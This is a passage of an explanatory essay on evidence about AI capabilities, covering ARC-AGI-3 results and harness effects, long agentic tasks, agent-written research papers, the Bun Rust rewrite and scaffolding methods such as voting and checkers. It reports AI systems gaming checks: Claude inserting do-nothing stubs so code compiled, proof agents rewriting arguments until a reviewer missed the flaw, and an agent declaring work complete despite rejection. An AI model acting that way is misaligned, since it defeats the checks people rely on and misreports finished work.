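where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median for the people who completed that level. The score can go slightly above 100% but no higher. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

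### From 0.50% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 0.37% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were then measured against the second-best of the ten people. In April, the Foundation switched the baseline to the median person, and Opus 4.6 took the lead with 0.50%. By comparison, a model that completed only the tutorial level of each five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

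The next versions did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives them 0.43% and 0.18%. Then scores rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games | Test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
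| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | provider's adapter |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't identify the test software. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% is close to Astra's score with the adapter and far from Astra's standard score, so the November tests probably used adapters too.

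Not every model has improved like this. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the Foundation's first set of puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A firm choosing a cheaper model can't assume it has the same abilities as the leading ones.

### What the two harnesses do differently

In both setups, the model receives each screen as text and replies with a move, but the setups differ in what the model can remember between moves. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI found in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the window holds about 42 screens at most, while a single level can take 50 actions.

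The adapter uses memory features the provider built for its own products. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. When OpenAI turned on these two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Neither harness contains advice about the games, which matters because such advice can raise the score on one game without helping on another. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three of the public games, and the Foundation then tried it on the rest. With its built-in strategy, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings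 that every customer can use. He grants that different settings for different providers make comparisons less fair.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the memory matters. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping the game history may have mattered more than keeping the reasoning.

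The widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares two models in two different setups, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The further rise to 99.9% used the same weights and came entirely from software, so a workaround removed most of the remaining weakness.

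Using the standard harness for every model keeps comparisons fair, and the Foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage with it. But the human testers could remember their own reasoning from move to move. The adapter score is the better guide for a firm buying a model, because the firm will normally use the provider's memory features.

### How the theories fare

The Foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median includes only people who completed the level. This is the best evidence so far for the reply about in-context learning, because Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people did, without any change to its weights.

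Although it learned from few actions, the adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 private games. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

These results count against Chollet's theory if the games were unfamiliar. The private games were new to the models, but the format had been public since a preview in July 2025, and labs may have trained on similar games. Such games suit reinforcement learning well because a program can generate them in large numbers and each one signals when the player has finished a level. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that labs trained on the Foundation's earlier puzzles or similar ones, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours correctly although nothing in its instructions mentioned it.

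Some evidence from July points the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on one genre of game, but the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. They also cover only one benchmark and one model, and Astra may be different.

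If labs did train on similar games, the results would still be consistent with Chollet's theory, because the games would no longer have been unfamiliar to the models. But the results would also count against the view that workarounds can't succeed, since targeted training would have made up for a weakness that experts considered fundamental. Labs would then need to train again for the next kind of task. A fairer test of the theory would use a new format that no lab had seen when it trained its model.

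LeCun's argument looks weaker in one respect. Astra worked out what its actions did and wrote the rules down in its own compact notation, which it used to track objects and plan sequences of moves. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a model of the moving guards, and used another script to check its predictions against what happened. This is a world model by any ordinary definition, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, OpenAI had not redesigned the system along the lines LeCun proposes.

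But the games are very easy to model. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and the screen arrives as clean text. A robot or a late-paying customer is less predictable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit world models, felt vindicated. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% came from an algorithmic advance or from more of the usual training.

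ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, which is about an agent that has to keep up with a changing world for years. Most of the games take a person a few minutes and keep the same rules throughout, so the model only has to remember what it learned until the game ends. The bookkeeper's job is much closer to the situation the hypothesis describes.

The gap between simulation and reality also worries some researchers who are optimistic about current methods. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them what technical obstacle could most plausibly prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described models that become extremely good at everything in benchmarks and training environments but never become as good at real work. He thought this unlikely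 because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.

GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence for the worry. It comes from the family with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the goal. Yet Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that it has extreme difficulty telling what the user wants it to do. This may be partly because a player can discover a game's goal by trying things until a level ends. The owner of a small firm gives no such signal, and may not notice for months that the model has recorded the grant in a way she didn't want.

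## Long open-ended tasks and tasks that no test can grade

Suppose the owner asks the bookkeeper whether the firm can afford a second van. She works out what the first van costs to run and asks how much new work the owner expects. On the second day, she notices that the biggest customer always pays late in winter, so she discards her annual figures and starts again month by month. She writes two pages of advice, but there is no correct answer to check them against, and the owner may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

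A model could fail at a long task because an early mistake can spoil later work. It could also fail at a task because no program can score the result, which makes it hard to train a model on that task. A task can have one of these problems without the other. Some very long tasks are easy to check, and a two-line reply to an angry customer can be hard to grade.

### How long tasks go wrong

Agents (models that use tools to work through a task) often keep acting on an early assumption after it has stopped being true. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of desktop computer work, includes a task in which the agent records approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues send messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the conditions on suppliers. Agents tended to stick to their existing plan. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one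 of the approvals. Across the whole test, every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Agents also lose details and instructions as they work. In another task from the same test, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF and collecting amounts and personal details from emails, bank records and an earlier claim. Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence, but by the time it submitted the form, it had lost track of the exact daily allowance and some of the attachments. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to agents keeping such details only in their condensed reasoning, where early information can disappear.

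Some agents stop too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents several days to write a research paper. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, although an AI reviewer it had consulted had just again recommended rejecting the paper.

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work the check was meant to verify. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes asking Claude to fix a large program until all its parts compiled, meaning they could be translated into a form the computer can run. Claude began replacing the functions that had errors with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. A bookkeeping agent told to make the bank reconciliation balance could similarly post the difference to a miscellaneous account.

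### Finishing a task or earning part of the marks

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent works with desktop applications and with replicas of online services such as email and banking. In some tasks it can ask a simulated user for missing information. A scorer compares the final state of the files and accounts with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

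Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available credit, at about $72 per task. It scores 83.5% on the previous version of the test, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Models also did worse on longer tasks within the new test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

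The scores in *OSWorld 2.0* suggest that agents usually stopped well short of full completion, although the paper describes it as a hard "last mile". Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% with partial credit, so it must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete ((54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4 ≈ 0.43).

Task length only partly explains how hard a task is for agents. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents. In one travel-booking task, for instance, a pop-up window keeps moving, so the close button is no longer where the screenshot showed it by the time the agent clicks.

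In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. These scores almost certainly include partial credit, because GPT-5.5 had earned 49.5% of the credit but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Astra's score is therefore comparable to Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not to the earlier full-completion rate of 20.6%.

Astra's partial credit isn't enough to work out how many tasks it completed. It completed about half of all the tasks if it averaged 43% on the ones it didn't finish, as Opus 4.8 did, but about a third if it averaged 60%. The two measures can also rank models differently. For example, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more credit than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

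The test setup can also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both measures for its scaffold, but it lets the model run commands directly on the test machine, whereas the official runs typically use the mouse and keyboard. It also uses a different model to judge the parts of the work that need a judge, which make up about 12% of the official score. OpenAI's figures come from its own simulations of how long the work takes, so even the comparison with 54.8% is rough.

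The completion rate is usually the more useful figure for the small firm. A half-finished expense claim may save the bookkeeper some time, but only if she can quickly see which parts are correct.

### Two research projects

Research often has no correct final state to check, whereas OSWorld tasks do, even when it takes 27 checks to describe. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

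One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did better than that.

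The graders still clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the choice of data and experiments seemed arbitrary and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the project on unfamiliar data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". He also thought the paper added little to earlier work. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the writing so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

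The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas failed. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so more money would probably not have saved the papers.

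Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw many of the same failures. This time the agent used up its money in just over two days, but it found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data.

The sample is very small, and two failures out of two are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The graders knew that a model had written the papers. They are also co-authors of the study, and its core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The scores were so low that a modest bias wouldn't have changed the verdicts. But we can't estimate from this study how often agents would succeed at research, especially at less ambitious projects.

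OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the everyday tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI says that agents still require significant human steering, particularly on complex tasks, and that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

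OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended work is the most likely to have an uncertain outcome, so the success rates are probably a poor guide to projects like the two that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

### Whether training could supply the judgement

One explanation for these failures is that models can't tell good work from bad. Another is that they can, at least partly, but training has never rewarded them for acting on it. Kirgis and colleagues have some evidence on this because experts and AI reviewers assessed the same papers. The AI reviewer here was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. Its final comments were remarkably close to the experts':

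| Paper | Expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Heavy hedging hides what the agent did | A 40-line hedged passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Unfamiliar data | A few failed signals don't show that none can work | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
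| Unfamiliar data | The paper mostly repeats earlier work | The paper largely confirms what people already expected |

The model could find serious flaws when it acted as a reviewer, but it was worse at weighing them. The AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar attention. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. A separate reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

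Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't say whether this one is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers could test the reviewer on both strong and weak papers that experts had already ranked.

To be useful for training, the reviewer would also have to recognise small improvements. In one of the runs, it gave ten drafts in a row a weak reject, so training would have had no higher-rated draft to reinforce.

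Experts could provide the scores, but they need days for a careful review and often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, assessed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A model trained on single verdicts like these would learn partly from chance differences between reviewers.

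*Mean Articulation Machines*, written for a journal issue on whether AI can do strategy, argues that the architecture of language models makes truly new ideas almost inaccessible to them, and that scientific and strategic breakthroughs are currently out of reach. In its account, training makes models favour whatever is most common in their data, and the usual methods of picking the next word then discard most of the unlikely options.

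The inference from rare words to rare ideas is weak, because a rare idea can be expressed in ordinary words. "Sell the van and hire one in summer" is an ordinary sentence, even if nobody has ever given this firm that advice. An answer's probability also depends on what is in the context window, so an answer that is rare in general can become likely once the model has seen the firm's figures. Reinforcement learning can also make an answer likely even if it was rare in the pretraining text.

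Still, the research projects fit this theory better than one might expect. The agents began with ideas that experts had also tried early on, and ran out of good ones when those failed. We would expect to see roughly this if models could produce only the obvious approaches, but also if training had rarely rewarded them for abandoning a failed approach and starting again. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an early belief.

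The evidence that models lack a training signal is stronger for spotting flaws, because they already do that fairly well. We don't know whether training could also teach them to find a better approach. An experiment could partly answer this by rewarding a model for expert-approved changes of direction on some research projects, then testing it on projects in another field.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

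Agents have completed at least one project far larger than either research paper. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In May 2026, he used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines of code. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, and he adopted it.

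Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model Anthropic had not yet released, so he is not a neutral source. There is some outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) looked in his copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to customers. Willison's finding doesn't confirm the cost or the estimate of a year.

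The old program made this task much easier than its size suggests. It already specified what the new one should do, down to small details, so the agents never had to decide what to build. Sumner also asked for a mechanical translation that kept the original's structure, which let the agents work through the 1,448 files largely one at a time. The first translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code worked at that point.

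Most of the remaining time went on errors that a computer could find. The compiler listed about 16,000 with their locations, and the agents divided them up. Then the agents turned to the tests, which contain over a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they ran on the new version exactly as they had on the old one. An agent that broke something could usually find out within minutes, whereas the owner of the small firm may wait a year to learn whether the second van was a mistake.

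Sumner's supervision also mattered, because he supplied much of the judgement that the research agents had to supply themselves. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. Two separate copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that had written it. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he noticed the empty stand-ins, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem disappeared within hours.

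The tests didn't catch all the faults that the translation introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one case, an agent had put in a temporary value of 64 and left a note to replace it later, but it was never replaced. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the new limit. The mistake, which is the same kind of lapse as the lost details in the expense claim, got past both the reviewers and a million checks.

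The small firm has jobs with similar advantages, such as moving five years of accounts to new software. The old ledger determines the right result, a program can compare the balances month by month, and each mismatch shows where to look. An agent could do much of this with a bookkeeper supervising. But the balances would still match if the agent lost the note explaining why half the van lease is private, so the bookkeeper would have to think to check the notes herself.

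## What scaffolds can add

A firm that buys a model usually can't change its weights, but a programmer can change the software around it in a few days. Early estimates of the benefit were high. Epoch AI's 2023 study *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated how much more computing power the initial training would have needed to match the gain from each technique for improving a trained model. It was typically 5 to 30 times as much, on benchmarks that suited the technique. Adding a technique cost less than a tenth as much as the original training, and often far less, although some techniques made each use of the model up to about 100 times as expensive. The study also counted better fine-tuning data, so scaffolds account for only part of these gains.

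AISafety.info notes that a simple scaffold captures most of the value in most applications, and that scaffolds haven't led to human-level AI by themselves, though some people expected them to improve so easily that they might.

### Tools and documents

A tool is the first thing to try, because it can do operations that models do unreliably, such as long multiplication or matching two lists of 300 amounts. This works only if the model calls the tool when it should, gives it the right input and copies the result correctly.

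A tool can also make a different method possible. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that Google built around its Gemini 3.1 models. On one problem about geometric tilings, the assistant turned the core of the question into a long list of yes-or-no conditions and ran a standard solver on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own tried to solve the problem by pure theory, which was far harder. It could also run code, but it had no lasting files in which to develop and test a larger program.

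Retrieving documents helps when a model lacks a fact or only half remembers it. On a problem in another branch of mathematics, the Google assistant looked up the exact statements of the theorems it needed. The models without access to the literature applied more general theorems and couldn't match their conditions to the problem.

Retrieval works only if the answer is in the store, the model searches for it and the search finds it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banks' conduct rules. When Qwen3.8-flash-next could reach the policy only by searching, it got 82.1% right, the worst result of the four. In a scaffold with a reviewer, it got 93.6% right, the best result. The small firm should therefore put a short rule, such as how to split the van lease, in the model's instructions. Search is more useful for the thousands of old invoices that don't fit there.

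### Splitting a task into steps

A scaffold can help a model keep track of details in a long task by splitting the task and giving each part a fresh context window with only what that part needs. This requires knowing where to divide the task and what each part needs from the others.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing work between a model and helper agents it could call on. The model had to rebuild a program from scratch after studying how the original behaved. Helpers with general roles, such as analysing requirements, designing the architecture and writing tests, lowered the scores of both models tested. Helpers with roles specific to this task raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Their roles were to study the original program, compare the new one with it and review the result before submission.

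Hu and colleagues suggest that the general helpers added coordination work and produced documents that didn't fit the details of the task. A firm might have the same problem if it copied an organisation chart and had a "junior bookkeeper" agent report to a "finance director" agent. Using separate agents to match bank lines and to check accruals against last month's list would be closer to the version that worked.

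Splitting a task has drawbacks even when it helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that one type of multi-agent system took 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. An error in one part can also spoil the whole result if nobody checks the parts before combining them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements in which independent agents multiplied a single agent's error rate by 17.2, and agents under a central coordinator multiplied it by 4.4. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so they indicate a general risk more than they predict the error rate for any one job.

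### Trying several times

Repeated attempts address inconsistency. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The firm benefits only if it has a checker that can pick out the good attempt. For some tasks, a nearly perfect checker exists. It may be hard to find the entry behind a $270 difference in the accounts, but once the model suggests one, anyone can compare it with the bill. The firm must also be able to undo failed attempts. It can do this by, for example, letting the model work on a copy of the ledger, but it can't undo a payment to the wrong supplier by trying again.

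Without a checker, the scaffold can take a vote. Suppose the model makes each of the 40 steps of the monthly close three times, with a 1% chance of error each time, and the scaffold keeps the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate is then 0.03% per step. This raises the chance of an error-free close from 67% to 99%, at three times the cost.

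The calculation depends entirely on the errors being independent. If an invoice is so faint that the model misreads it every time, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. The gain shrinks quickly as more of the 1% comes from causes like this:

| Share of errors common to all three answers | Error per step after voting | Chance of a clean 40-step close |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 99% |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 95% |
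| Half | 0.51% | 82% |
| All | 1% | 67% |

More votes barely help. If half the errors are common to all the answers, even a hundred votes leave an error rate of 0.5% per step. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N voters are each right with probability p and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

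p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the votes are uncorrelated, this falls towards zero as N grows. With a correlation of 0.3, fifteen votes reduce it about as much as three independent votes would, and adding more votes never reduces it as much as four independent votes would.

Voting can still be very effective. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points with no further training. The gain tends to fall as the model's accuracy on a single attempt improves.

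Polling different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the best one, which explains some of the shortfall. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Using models from two developers should therefore help, but perhaps less as models improve.

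### A million moves without an error

The most impressive use of splitting and voting so far is on the Tower of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle that Apple's researchers had used to test other companies' reasoning models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

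Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call includes the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. MAKER collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and in the worst case all its wrong answers agree, the chance of choosing the right move is

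1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly without voting. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance rises to 35%, and with a lead of three, to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with a lead of three, and it made every move correctly.

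MAKER also had to deal with errors shared across votes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted replies were often confused as well. MAKER discarded both kinds instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment is strong evidence that software can stop small slips from adding up. It doesn't show that software can do so on any long task, because the researchers knew the right decomposition in advance and supplied the strategy. Given that strategy, a model needs only the position of the disks and the last move to choose the next one, and its replies are short enough for a program to compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and deliberately left out insight, meaning the work of finding a strategy.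 They report promising early results from having models divide up long multiplications themselves, but consider it an open question which important problems resist such a division.

Part of the bookkeeper's job is like the puzzle. Each of the 300 monthly bills is a separate task whose answer is an account, an amount and a date, so three attempts at one are easy to compare. Her advice on the second van is nothing like the puzzle, because nobody could have listed her decision to start again as a step beforehand.

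### When the checker is weak

Independent checking is meant to catch errors that a model misses in its own work. It relies on the checker rarely accepting wrong answers and, in particular, not making the same mistakes as the model.

Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also passes wrong ones with probability f, and the scaffold keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

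p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a model succeeds 30% of the time and a checker passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, an answer that passes has an 81% chance of being right, however many attempts the model makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used this kind of argument to show that retrying can't make up for a weak model. On two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests, less accurate models also produced more wrong programs that passed.

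Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from accepting wrong answers. To see why, suppose the model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half, again averaging 30%. With the same checker and up to three attempts per task, the firm gets right answers on 45% of tasks and accepts wrong answers on 17%. Allowing up to ten attempts raises right answers only to 47% but accepted wrong answers to 36%. Most of the extra attempts go to tasks the model can't do, where any answer the checker accepts is wrong.

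The checker may also test the wrong thing. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models often reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. Repeated attempts didn't remove the problem, and it was worse on harder questions. Similarly, checking only the total in the firm's books would miss two $90 mistakes in opposite directions.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

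Google's assistant combines all these mechanisms. A coordinating agent agrees on the goals with the user and divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's drafts. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, the assistant solved 23 of 48 problems (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of its agents, scored 19%. Epoch AI ran the test without letting the developers see the problems, and the 48% was a record when Google announced it in May 2026.

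The scaffold's design accounts for only part of the 29-point difference. The assistant had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's standard harness, which offers Python but limits tokens. The assistant could also use Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that is stronger on such problems. A fairer test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same budget for repeated attempts. A separate run of the assistant without Deep Think would show how much that model added.

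The reviewing agents had mixed success. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the assistant on an open question in group theory. It produced a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the proof and knew how to fill the gap, which settled the question. But Zheng and colleagues describe two ways reviewing goes wrong. Sometimes an agent that can't repair an argument rewrites it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. This is fairly rare, but it makes the flaw harder for people to find too. In other cases the agents never agree and the argument gets worse with every revision, which the researchers call a "death spiral". A firm can limit that by capping the number of revisions and then passing the work to a person.

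### Whether better models make scaffolds redundant

Sceptics of scaffolds argue that the next model will make them unnecessary. ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's second set of puzzles, is a good example. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a scaffold by Johan Land, an independent researcher, that led the ARC-AGI-2 ranking at the start of February 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each puzzle up to 29 times, using text, pictures or code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and chose two answers. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best commercial model without the scaffold, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

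Land's records from the public puzzles show how much depended on selecting the right attempt. At least one attempt was right on 144 of 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. The judges found seven right answers that a majority vote would have missed. On one of those grids, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. But agreement was a good sign on easier grids. On 37 of them, the system stopped after the first eight attempts because they agreed so well, and it was right on 36. A firm could accept entries on which several attempts agree and send the rest to the bookkeeper.

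Within days of the official result, an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Land had already written that newer models were narrowing the gap at a fraction of the cost. This supports the sceptics, but Deep Think uses a lot of computing power per question (an earlier version cost $77.16 per puzzle), so Google may have built some of the same repeated searching into it. Also, nobody compared the new model with and without a scaffold like Land's. He expects such a scaffold would still help, but by less.

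Other evidence also suggests that stronger models need less help with familiar tasks. On a standard test of software repair, Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. *HarnessX* (2026), in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's scaffold, reports its largest gain, 44 points, for a small model on simulated household tasks. GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 points on the same tasks, but nothing on a broad set of research questions.

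On less familiar work, stronger models can gain more from scaffolds than weaker ones do. In the experiments on rebuilding whole programs, weaker models did no better with an elaborate scaffold than with a minimal one, while the two strongest gained between 7 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues think only capable models can make use of the more elaborate scaffold. They also point out that developers may have trained models specifically on software repair, which would reduce the need for a scaffold there. The most striking example of a scaffold helping one of the strongest models is still GPT-6 Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with better memory software.

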